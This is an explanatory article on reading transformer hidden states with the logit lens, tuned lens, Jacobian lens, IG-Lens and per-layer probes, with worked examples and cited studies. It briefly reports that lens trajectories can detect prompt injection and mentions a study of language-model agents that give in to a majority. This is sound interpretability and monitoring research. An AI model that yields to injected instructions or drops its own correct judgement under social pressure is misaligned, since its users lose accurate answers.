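# Reading transformer layers with the logit lens and probes, and predicting outputs from those readings during decoding

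## Layers, hidden states and the two directions of computation

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, several dozen in a model of ordinary size, and each layer passes a revised set of vectors to the next. Users see only the result of the last layer, but the vectors in between are arrays of numbers that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can save and study.

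Two methods for reading hidden states have become standard. The *logit lens* takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own output step to it, which gives a next-token prediction without the remaining layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a chosen fact from the vector, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, without changing the model. Researchers use both to find the layers in which a prediction forms. Some also use the readings while the model is generating text, to flag a doubtful answer, change the chosen token or skip the remaining layers.

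### From text to vectors and back

The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that shows a model's internal vectors to people with no background in machine learning. A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens. Common words usually get one token each and rarer words get several. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, "Colosseum" takes four, so the whole prompt is ten tokens long, not counting any marker the software adds at the start.

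The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and uses that row as the token's initial vector. The logit lens was first used on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), reports that the table in the largest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, with 1,600 numbers in each row.

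From there on, every layer adds something to the vector. Write h(l) for the hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer l, and h(0) for the embedding. Then

h(l) = h(l−1) + f(h(l−1))

where f stands for whatever layer l computes. In their survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, split f into its two parts:

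a(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = a(l) + FeedForward(a(l))

Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, so f depends on the hidden states at those positions as well as the one at the current position. The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, so h(l) is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to l have added. The formulas leave out a normalisation that most current models apply to the input of each part, but the outputs are still added in the same way.

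Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream itself does no processing. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, which frees space for other information. They also found that the embeddings and the output matrix mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves many dimensions for intermediate results that don't directly affect the next token. This is one reason to use probes as well as the logit lens, since the lens reads a hidden state through the output matrix, while a probe can detect a pattern anywhere in the vector.

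At the top of the stack, the output step turns the last hidden state into a prediction. A final normalisation, written LN, rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding* matrix W_U multiplies the result and gives one score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary token. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

z = W_U · LN(h(L))

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u

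Here L is the number of layers. Each row of W_U belongs to one token, and the logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised state, so "Rome" has a high logit when the state points in the direction of the "Rome" row. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of roughly 87%, 12% and 2%. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, so a token whose logit is two higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as likely. The normalisation has to come before the multiplication because, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) notes, training fits W_U to normalised vectors.

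Since the last hidden state is a sum, an analyst can also split the logit for "Rome" into a share from each layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as direct logit attribution. The split is exact only if the analyst holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed, because that scale depends on the whole vector.

The embedding matrix represents the current token, while the unembedding matrix represents the token that should follow. Unembedding therefore doesn't simply undo embedding, despite its name, even in GPT-2, which uses the same table for both. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, where a token goes straight from embedding to unembedding. The best such a model can do is guess the next token from the current one, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama".

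### The grid

Every token position has its own hidden state after every layer, so the whole computation can be drawn as a grid. In the grid below for the Colosseum prompt, h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l and token position t, and the four columns for "Colosseum" are drawn as one.

| | The | Colosseum | is | in | the | city | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output: guess at | token 2 | tokens 3–6 | token 7 | token 8 | token 9 | token 10 | **token 11: "Rome"** |
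| Layer L | h(L, 1) | h(L, 2–5) | h(L, 6) | h(L, 7) | h(L, 8) | h(L, 9) | **h(L, 10)** |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | **…** |
| Layer 2 | h(2, 1) | h(2, 2–5) | h(2, 6) | h(2, 7) | h(2, 8) | h(2, 9) | **h(2, 10)** |
| Layer 1 | h(1, 1) | h(1, 2–5) | h(1, 6) | h(1, 7) | h(1, 8) | h(1, 9) | **h(1, 10)** |
| Embedding | h(0, 1) | h(0, 2–5) | h(0, 6) | h(0, 7) | h(0, 8) | h(0, 9) | **h(0, 10)** |

The model fills the grid from the bottom row up. Each cell depends on the cell directly below it and, through attention, on cells further left in that lower row. It never depends on cells to its right, a restriction called causal masking. Filling the whole grid once is a *forward pass*, and a row's position in the grid is its *depth*.

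GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers, so the grid for a ten-token prompt contains 490 vectors, embeddings included. That is 784,000 numbers, too many to read directly. The lens and the probe both reduce each vector to something legible, such as a word, a rank or a yes-or-no label, which is usually printed in the vector's cell. The plots in *interpreting GPT* have the same orientation as the table above and show the top-ranked token in each cell. Lincroft and colleagues instead give each token a row.

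The other direction is *token time*, the order in which the model generates tokens. The forward pass ends with probabilities for token 11. A sampling rule picks one token, say "Rome", and the software appends it to the text and runs the model again. "Rome" now has a column of its own, and it enters that column at the bottom, as an embedding, exactly as if a user had typed it. (In practice the software stores what attention needs from the old columns so as not to recompute them. That saves time and leaves the results the same.)

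A result first computed at layer 20 in one column can reach later columns through attention, but only at layer 21 or above. It can reach their early layers only through the emitted token, which carries the choice but none of the probabilities behind it. The bottom cell of the new column is therefore the same whether "Italy" was a close second or a distant one.

"Early" in a model's processing can therefore mean either in the lower layers, within the computation of a single token, or many tokens ago. If a model replies "Rome" at once, most of what interests an analyst happens within one forward pass. But if it first writes out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary tokens before the answer, the work spans hundreds of columns, and reading the layers of one column covers only a small part of it.

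### Which cell to read, and what to ask of it

The last column, in bold above, is the natural choice for studying the answer to a prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that causal masking gives only the last position access to the entire input. The paper examines a 32-layer model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The analyst holds the last position fixed and takes a reading at every layer from bottom to top. These readings form a *layer trajectory*, for instance the rank of "Rome" after layer 1, after layer 2 and so on.

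Other columns can be worth reading too. With a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues read the state over "Tower" at layer 20 and found "France" in first place and "Paris" in third, although neither word had appeared in the prompt. The model computes a prediction at every position, so the top cell over "city" holds a guess at what follows "city", not an answer to the prompt as a whole. When the same researchers had thirteen philosophy graduate students try the logit lens in a workshop, participants were confused to find predictions at every input position and not just at the end. Answers that span several tokens can also cause confusion. If the answer had been "Colosseum", the last column of the prompt would have shown at best the first of its four tokens.

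People most often use the grid to find when the answer appears. In the Colosseum example, this is the *settling layer*, the first layer from which "Rome" stays the top prediction through the last layer. The settling layer can vary greatly with the prompt. *interpreting GPT* reports that GPT-2's predictions often came close to their final form long before the last layer. But when the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma", the correct word didn't reach the top until the very last layers, even though the model only had to copy it.

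A more ambitious question is whether the information needed for an answer appears in a consistent order across layers. For example, "Italy" might appear before "Rome", or the last digit of a sum might become available before the first. If such an order were stable across prompts, it would start to look like a sequence of processing stages. Probes are useful here because this information may not be a word the model is about to output, and many facts have no single token that names them.

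The readings could in principle warn of an error before the model outputs a token, because every hidden state in the last column is computed before the sampling rule picks the token. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) used trajectories to detect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the input), often with near-perfect accuracy. This result is somewhat encouraging, but recognising an unusual input is probably easier than recognising an ordinary question that the model is about to get wrong.

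The same difficulty applies to all three questions. A reading shows that information is *decodable*, meaning that the lens or probe can recover it, but not that later layers use it. A token can rank first at layer 10 and drop out of the top ranks by layer 15, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a highly ranked token.

### Where the two methods came from

The linear classifier probe on intermediate layers goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks and trained it to name the object in the image, without altering the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, which like a transformer adds each block's output to a running total, the classifiers' error on validation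 images fell almost without interruption, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Barez and colleagues trace similar classifiers on language representations to 2015.

Alain and Bengio noted that this curve rises with depth even though no layer can add information about the image, since each layer works only from the previous layer's output. The probes must therefore be measuring how accessible the information is to a simple classifier rather than how much of it there is. For language models, the argument holds for a whole row of the grid but not for a single column, because attention brings in information from other positions. If a probe's accuracy jumps at layer 12 of the last column, the information may have become easier for the probe to read there, or it may have just arrived from another position.

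The logit lens came four years later, in *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist that supplied the GPT-2 figures above. It required no training. The post applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into token scores, to the earlier hidden states. Nothing guarantees that this will give sensible words. A model could compute the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors into new coordinates at every layer, and the unembedding would then produce gibberish everywhere except at the top. The post suggests that the lens works on GPT-2 because a layer that only adds to its input tends to leave the coordinates alone, and because a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and the lens worked much less well on some later models. The post presented the lens as a partial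 view of what the hidden states contain.

The logit lens and probes both need the model's hidden states, and the lens also needs the unembedding matrix. Commercial chat services generally don't give outsiders access to either, so most published results come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Belrose and colleagues, for example, worked with GPT-2, BLOOM, Pythia and other models of up to 20 billion parameters. Most exceptions come from developers who study their own models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers used a method related to the logit lens to read Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each position and layer. When they asked the model to count to five, the word "halfway" appeared in the readings from intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the reply. Outside researchers cannot repeat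 that reading on the same model, but they can try the method on an open-weight one.

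## Reading the next-token prediction at every layer

The logit lens is now one of several lenses. All of them pass a hidden state through the model's own output step, but most change the hidden state first, and that change can alter the conclusions researchers draw.

### The procedure

The logit lens makes no change at all. Its steps are:

1. Choose a token position, usually the last one.
2. Run the model once and store the hidden state at that position after every layer, from h(0) to h(L).
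3. Apply the model's own final normalisation to each stored state.
4. Multiply each result by the unembedding matrix.
5. Apply the softmax and record the readings for each layer.

In symbols, the lens distribution at layer l is

q(l) = softmax(W_U · LN(h(l)))

At the last layer, q(L) is the model's actual output p, so the analyst can use it to test the code. If the two don't match, there is a mistake somewhere, such as a normalisation applied twice. The same equality makes the last layer useless for comparing lenses. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, compares two lenses on open models, so it leaves the last layer out of every range it analyses.

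Step 3 can be done in more than one way. The normalisation ends with a learned scaling of each coordinate, but the original plots in *interpreting GPT* use states from before that scaling. Two sets of "logit lens" numbers for the same model may therefore differ a little.

The model computes its output from h(l) plus everything the remaining layers add. As Belrose and colleagues describe it, the logit lens sets those additions to zero. A reading at layer 12 is thus the prediction the model would make if layers 13 and above contributed nothing. The model never runs this way, and ordinary training doesn't optimize the layer-12 state to work without the later layers.

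### What to record

Analysts usually reduce the distribution at each layer to a few numbers.

- The *rank* of a token is its place when all tokens are sorted by logit, with 1 at the top.
- The *probability* of a token v is its entry in the distribution, q(l, v).
- *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread: H(l) = −Σ q(l, v) · log₂ q(l, v). It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and about 15.6 bits when all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are equally likely. Its usual course over depth differs between model families.
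- *KL divergence* from the final distribution measures how far a layer still is from the output: D(p ‖ q(l)) = Σ p(v) · log₂ [p(v) / q(l, v)]. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.
- The *settling layer*, defined in the previous section, reduces a whole trajectory to one number.

Measuring rank or probability requires choosing a target token. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* use the model's own final choice rather than the correct next word, so a trajectory can converge on an error. In one of the post's examples, the source text continues "model with 175" with "billion", but GPT-2's intermediate layers predicted "million" and its last layers predicted a comma. In another, the fragment "aut" first led to "oreceptor" and only later to the correct "oregressive". GPT-2's early guesses were often wrong but sensible, although the very first layers sometimes gave nonsense.

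Names that span several tokens need a rule for ranking them. *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of each content word in a name, skipping words like "University", and takes the best rank among those tokens. This is workable but generous, since a first token such as "Col" could begin many words besides "Colosseum".

KL divergence is easy to misread as a distance. D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, and the divergences along a path through a third distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. The first version of *interpreting GPT* misread it this way. Its plots seemed to show the hidden state jumping away from the input token in the first layer and then moving smoothly towards the output. After readers objected, nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead and found a much smaller jump.

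### An example with three tokens

Readings at different layers can give different predictions, even in a tiny model. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with unembedding rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and the hidden states after layers 1, 2 and 3 are (0.2, 0.5), (1, 1.2) and (3, 1). The example omits normalisation, which in two dimensions would reduce each of these states to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each logit is therefore the dot product of the hidden state and the token's unembedding row. At layer 1, the logits are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.7 for C.

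| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0.2, 0.5) | (1, 1.2) | (3, 1) |
| Probability of A | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Probability of B | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Probability of C | 0.15 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Rank of A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.44 | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| KL from final (bits) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0 |

The probability of A rises at every layer, but A becomes the top token only at layer 3, so layer 3 is the settling layer. An analyst who plotted only A's probability would see steady progress, while one who plotted only the top token would see B, B, A and might conclude that the model changed its answer at the end. Between layers 1 and 2, A and B both gain probability from C. Entropy falls over this step even though B, the wrong token, is still on top, so a more confident distribution isn't necessarily closer to the right answer.

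Now suppose that layer 3 swaps the two coordinates and then adds (1.8, 0). The layer-2 state (1, 1.2) becomes (1.2, 1) and then (3, 1), as in the table. A lens that makes the same swap at layer 2 before applying the unembedding gives A a logit of 1.2 and B a logit of 1. A now ranks first with a probability of 0.54, and the settling layer moves from 3 to 2. The model and the prompt haven't changed, so the settling layer depends on the lens as well as the model.

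### Why the logit lens fails on some models

The swap in the example is artificial, but the problem also occurs in real models. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and got no useful information. A variant that kept the last layer in place helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues later found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also worked badly on BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In both, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, the early readings almost never looked like the input.

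Part of the explanation is that the logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero. Those layers may add a vector whose average across texts is far from zero. The output step then comes to depend on that average, and without it the state is unlike anything the output step received in training.

The rest is *representational drift*, meaning that the same information can lie in different directions at different layers. Belrose and colleagues measured drift by comparing how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together at each layer. In Pythia 12B, another EleutherAI model, these patterns became less alike the further apart two layers were. A few coordinates had extremely high variance, and two of these, which appeared at layer 4, dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them. The unembedding matrix fits the directions used at the final layer, so it inaccurately decodes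 states that use different directions.

The lens can also mislead when its words look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens distribution over a large body of text and compared it with the model's average output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, while the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. So the lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little, which weakens the common picture of a trajectory as a belief updated layer by layer. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 on average, we can expect that probability to rise by the last layer whatever the prompt, so the rise isn't evidence that the model has worked something out.

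### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a correction for every layer. The *tuned lens* multiplies the hidden state by a matrix M(l) and adds a vector b(l) before the usual output step:

TunedLens(l) = softmax(W_U · LN(M(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

The vector b(l) represents what later layers add on average, and M(l) converts the directions used at layer l into those used at the last layer. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of D(p ‖ TunedLens(l)) over a large sample of text, while the model stays frozen. Each matrix begins as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, so training starts close to the plain logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million in total. A full set of maps took under an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

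The trained maps reduced the bias substantially and predicted the actual next token better than the logit lens in every model family tested, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A map trained for one layer also usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss in performance, which supported the drift explanation. The loss grew as the two layers' patterns of variation became less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss. The maps still worked after the model was trained further. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as one trained on Vicuna directly.

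Belrose and colleagues compared the settling layer, which they call prediction depth, with how long Pythia 12B took to learn each question during training. They expected questions that took longer to learn to settle at later layers. With the tuned lens, the two measures correlated positively on all eleven sets of questions. With the logit lens, the correlation was weaker on eight of the eleven sets and negative on two of them. For QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that harder examples settle earlier.

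These models date from 2023 or before, but newer models show the same difference. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained the same type of lens on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens ranked the model's final token first out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 at about 20% of positions as early as layer 1. The logit lens almost never did so until the late layers.

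### Whether the trained map supplies the answer

The early appearance of "Rome" at layer 5 may come from the lens rather than the model. M(l) has as many entries as the square of the hidden state's length, which is 2.56 million per layer for the largest GPT-2, and a map that large might find the answer itself.

Belrose and colleagues give two replies. First, the map is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so training does not reward the map for learning facts that the model lacks. Second, they searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens, erased them inside the model by setting them to their average value, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but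 little effect on the model.

The replies rule out a lens that adds outside knowledge or depends on features the model ignores, but the lens could still predict results that the model hasn't computed yet. The output p depends on every later layer, and training fits the map at layer 5 to predict the results of those layers from any clue available. Even a map applied to the bare embedding could learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Some of the 20% at layer 1 may come from such word pairs, although Lombardo and colleagues interpret it as predictive information already present in the state.

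*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, provides evidence that tuned lenses anticipate the model's output. They tried three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the stack, while the Jacobian lens, which the paper introduces, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In roughly the first third of the stack, the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b(l), so it was not using the input there. This seems a serious problem for studying intermediate steps, but it matters much less if the goal is only to forecast the output early.

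Tuned-lens readings also contain information beyond the model's prediction. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. At each layer, they kept only the tuned-lens scores of the top two tokens, in practice "yes" and "no". From the trajectories of these scores across layers alone, probes could recover much of the information about properties of the object that weren't in the question. Two prompts can therefore produce different trajectories for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence in its answer.

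### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, replaces the trained map with a measurement of the model's own sensitivity. Nudge one number in the hidden state at layer l, let the remaining layers run, and see how each number in the last hidden state moves. The table of all these responses is called a Jacobian. It depends on the prompt and the position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

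J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ from t onwards

J-lens(l) = softmax(W_U · LN(J(l) · h(l)))

Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average includes later positions t′ as well as the current one, so a J-lens reading lists words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. It is only sometimes a guess at the next token. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 departs from the formula by stopping at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

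The three-token example shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. Layer 3 swaps the coordinates and adds (1.8, 0). The Jacobian of that operation is the swap alone, because adding a constant doesn't change the derivative. From the hidden state at layer 2, the J-lens therefore gives A a probability of 0.54. From the same state, a perfectly trained tuned lens would learn both the swap and the constant and give A 0.88, the model's final value, one layer before the model has computed it. The logit lens, also applied to that state, gives A 0.44 and ranks B first.

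Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed this word among its top tokens at some layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, with a small lead over the logit lens on multi-step factual questions and a larger one on tasks such as arithmetic and planning a rhyme. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost none of the words in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected, since it is trained to predict that token. On multi-step questions, erasing a word's J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing its direction under either of the other lenses.

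However, of the three lenses, the J-lens agreed least with the model's next-token prediction through most of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, but it makes the J-lens a poor tool for finding the layer where a prediction settles. Its readings were also mostly noise in the first third of the model. Like the other lenses, it gives single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". It also simplifies by using a single average matrix per layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a refinement that sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each.

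Attempts to replicate the results outside Anthropic have had mixed success. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and finds the comparison of lenses persuasive. A small re-implementation on GPT-2 reached the opposite conclusion, because the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

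This failure counts less against the J-lens because Gurnee and colleagues also found that it did worse on next-token agreement, and because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens's worse results on tokens up to five places ahead are harder to dismiss, since its definition suggests an advantage there. But the test didn't cover intermediate words that the model doesn't output, and it used at most 150 text sequences. Its models had no more than 355 million parameters, and the J-lens may need a larger one.

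The GPT-2 experiments also showed why it helps to check a lens's top tokens as well as its ranks. A stripped-down version of the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens at seven layers, but it had produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well on average rank without extracting anything from the prompt.

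### Splitting a probability between layers

The lenses so far show how strong a prediction is at each layer, but not how much each layer contributed to it. Direct logit attribution measures these contributions for logits. They don't carry over to probabilities because the softmax combines all the logits. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes a way to split the probability into layer contributions that add up.

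The method builds on integrated gradients, a technique that follows a path between two inputs and adds up the small changes in the output along the way. Nguyen draws a path that starts at a baseline state, passes through the hidden state of each chosen layer in order, and ends at the last one. Let f(h) be the probability that the output step gives the target token for a state h. The change in f over a segment of the path depends only on its endpoints:

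IG(l) = f(h(l)) − f(h(l−1))

Adding all the segments cancels every intermediate term, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves exactly the final probability minus the baseline probability. In the three-token example, with layer 1 as the baseline, layer 2 adds 0.08 to A's probability and layer 3 adds 0.44, for a total rise of 0.52, from 0.36 to 0.88.

But f(h(l)) is the logit lens probability at layer l, so the method's default form, although derived with integrals, subtracts each layer's logit lens reading from the next layer's. It can't correct drift or bias, because any distortion in the readings carries over into the differences, but it does show clearly where a token gains or loses probability. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The token "capital" gets 0.96 of its probability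 by layer 12, loses 0.08 at layer 14, and gains the same amount back at layer 15. For "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi", layer 16 alone contributes 0.59.

The shares also depend on which layers the analyst includes. Layer 12 was the lowest layer listed in that case, so its 0.96 covers everything gained between the baseline and layer 12. Nguyen acknowledges this, and also that the method ignores a layer's indirect effects through the layers above it. Nguyen describes a test that would disable the layer with the largest share and check whether this hurts the prediction more than disabling any other layer, but hasn't yet run it. For now, the shares measure when a token becomes readable and don't establish which layer caused it.

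### What the trained maps reveal about depth

Lombardo and colleagues study the lenses' trained maps instead of the words they predict. Each map is a matrix M(l) equal to the identity plus a correction. The researchers use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which that correction is strongest, and call the space spanned by those directions the readout subspace. They compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers with a score from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

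Across all eight models, the score rises over the lower layers, stays nearly level, and then falls towards the top. Lombardo and colleagues therefore divide the layers into three phases. Candidate tokens appear in the first (20% of the layers on average), the model chooses among them in the second (59%), and the chosen token aligns with the unembedding in the last (21%). In larger models, it is mostly the middle phase that gets longer. If this division is right, it would explain why the logit lens works only near the top, since the chosen token isn't aligned with the unembedding until the last phase.

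However, the method partly determines the number of phases. The procedure places one boundary in each half of the stack, so it will divide any curve of this shape into three. Smooth single-peaked curves fit the scores well, which supports the general shape but not sharp boundaries. The strongest directions are those in which the lens changes the state most, so this measure leaves out the part of the state that passes through unchanged, which can also help the prediction.

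### Choosing a lens

| Lens | Change to h(l) before the output step | Fitting | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | A first look, especially at late layers | Drift and bias at early layers |
| Tuned lens | M(l) · h(l) + b(l) | Training on about 65 million tokens | Early forecasts of the output | Can skip intermediate steps |
| J-lens | J(l) · h(l) | Averaging over 10 to 1,000 short prompts | Unspoken intermediate words | Poor match with the next token |
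| IG-Lens | None, then subtracts the previous reading | None | Gains and losses that add up | Inherits the faults of the logit lens |

The logit lens remains the sensible starting point. It takes almost no compute and has no trained parts that could learn the answer themselves. Gurnee and colleagues found it very useful in practice and preferred it to the tuned lens for studying internal computation. However, a blank result at an early layer is nearly meaningless, because the information may be there in directions that the unembedding can't read.

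The tuned lens has the stronger case for identifying settling layers or stopping the computation early, since both depend on how soon the output becomes predictable. The J-lens has the stronger evidence for finding intermediate steps, such as "Mars" on the way to "red", though so far mainly on large models. It is also now fairly easy to obtain. Gurnee and colleagues' version beat the other two lenses with as few as ten prompts, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made J-lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. IG-Lens is worth adding when the logit lens already gives good readings and the aim is to find the layers at which the prediction of a token strengthened or weakened.

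Sometimes the choice of lens makes no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses in place of the logit lens. It found no sign of a significant effect on its results across 100 held-out prompts, though it describes the check as exploratory. The only way to find out whether the choice matters is to run a second lens. If the settling layer moves by ten layers when the lens changes, it shouldn't be reported as a single number.

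A ready-made lens may also have been fitted to a slightly different model. *Silent Dissent* found that Neuronpedia's J-lens for Gemma came from the base model, while the paper's agents ran on the instruction-tuned version. The researchers fitted a new lens on 100 passages of Wikipedia text and kept the old one as a secondary check.

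## Training a probe at every layer

A lens can't show a fact that no single token expresses, such as whether a request needs a web search, so researchers train a probe to recover it. A probe learns its own direction in the hidden state, which makes it more flexible than a lens but also gives it more ways to score well for the wrong reason.

### The procedure

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the steps in training a probe at every layer. The researchers tried to identify what a user's request would require, using the hidden states of four open chat models, taken before the model began its reply. One label, Source, separates requests that need outside information ("What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?") from those that don't ("Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?").

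1. Define the label precisely enough that two people would assign it in the same way. For World Effect, the label for whether a request changes anything, Choo and colleagues went by the verbs alone. "Find a hotel" is therefore read-only, even if the user intends to book one.
2. Choose the token position before seeing any results. They used the last token of the prompt.
3. Balance the classes. Three two-way labels give eight combinations, and each had 200 of the 1,600 training requests.
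4. Keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Half of the training requests came in families of eight about one scenario, and no family appeared in both the training and test data.
5. Save the hidden states and fit one regularised linear classifier per layer, leaving the model frozen.
6. Test on held-out data, then on data that differ from the training set in some systematic way. Choo and colleagues had 920 test requests, some from subject areas that they had reserved for testing, and another 220 with deliberately misleading wording.
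7. Repeat with other random seeds and splits, and report the spread. Choo and colleagues resampled their test set 10,000 times, which measures uncertainty from the test examples but not from the choice of training examples.

### The classifier and its loss

For a two-way label, the probe turns a hidden state h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The vector w has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. A logit in the output step is also a dot product, so w works like an extra row of the unembedding matrix, trained to predict the label instead of a token. A label with more than two values needs one such vector per value and a softmax in place of σ.

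Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The true label y is 0 or 1, and the sum runs over N training examples. With natural logarithms, an example adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives its true label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The last term, a constant α times the sum of the squared weights, penalizes large weights.

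The penalty matters because Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. With only 1,600 examples, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so training accuracy is not evidence that the hidden states encode the labels. The grammaticality study chose α on a separate development set, while Choo and colleagues used the same standard setting at every layer. They also rescaled each coordinate to the same mean and variance so that the penalty didn't depend on the scale of the numbers at each layer.

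### Comparing curves

One probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Curves for different labels aren't directly comparable, because guessing works better when there are fewer values to choose from. The usual correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect probe at 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

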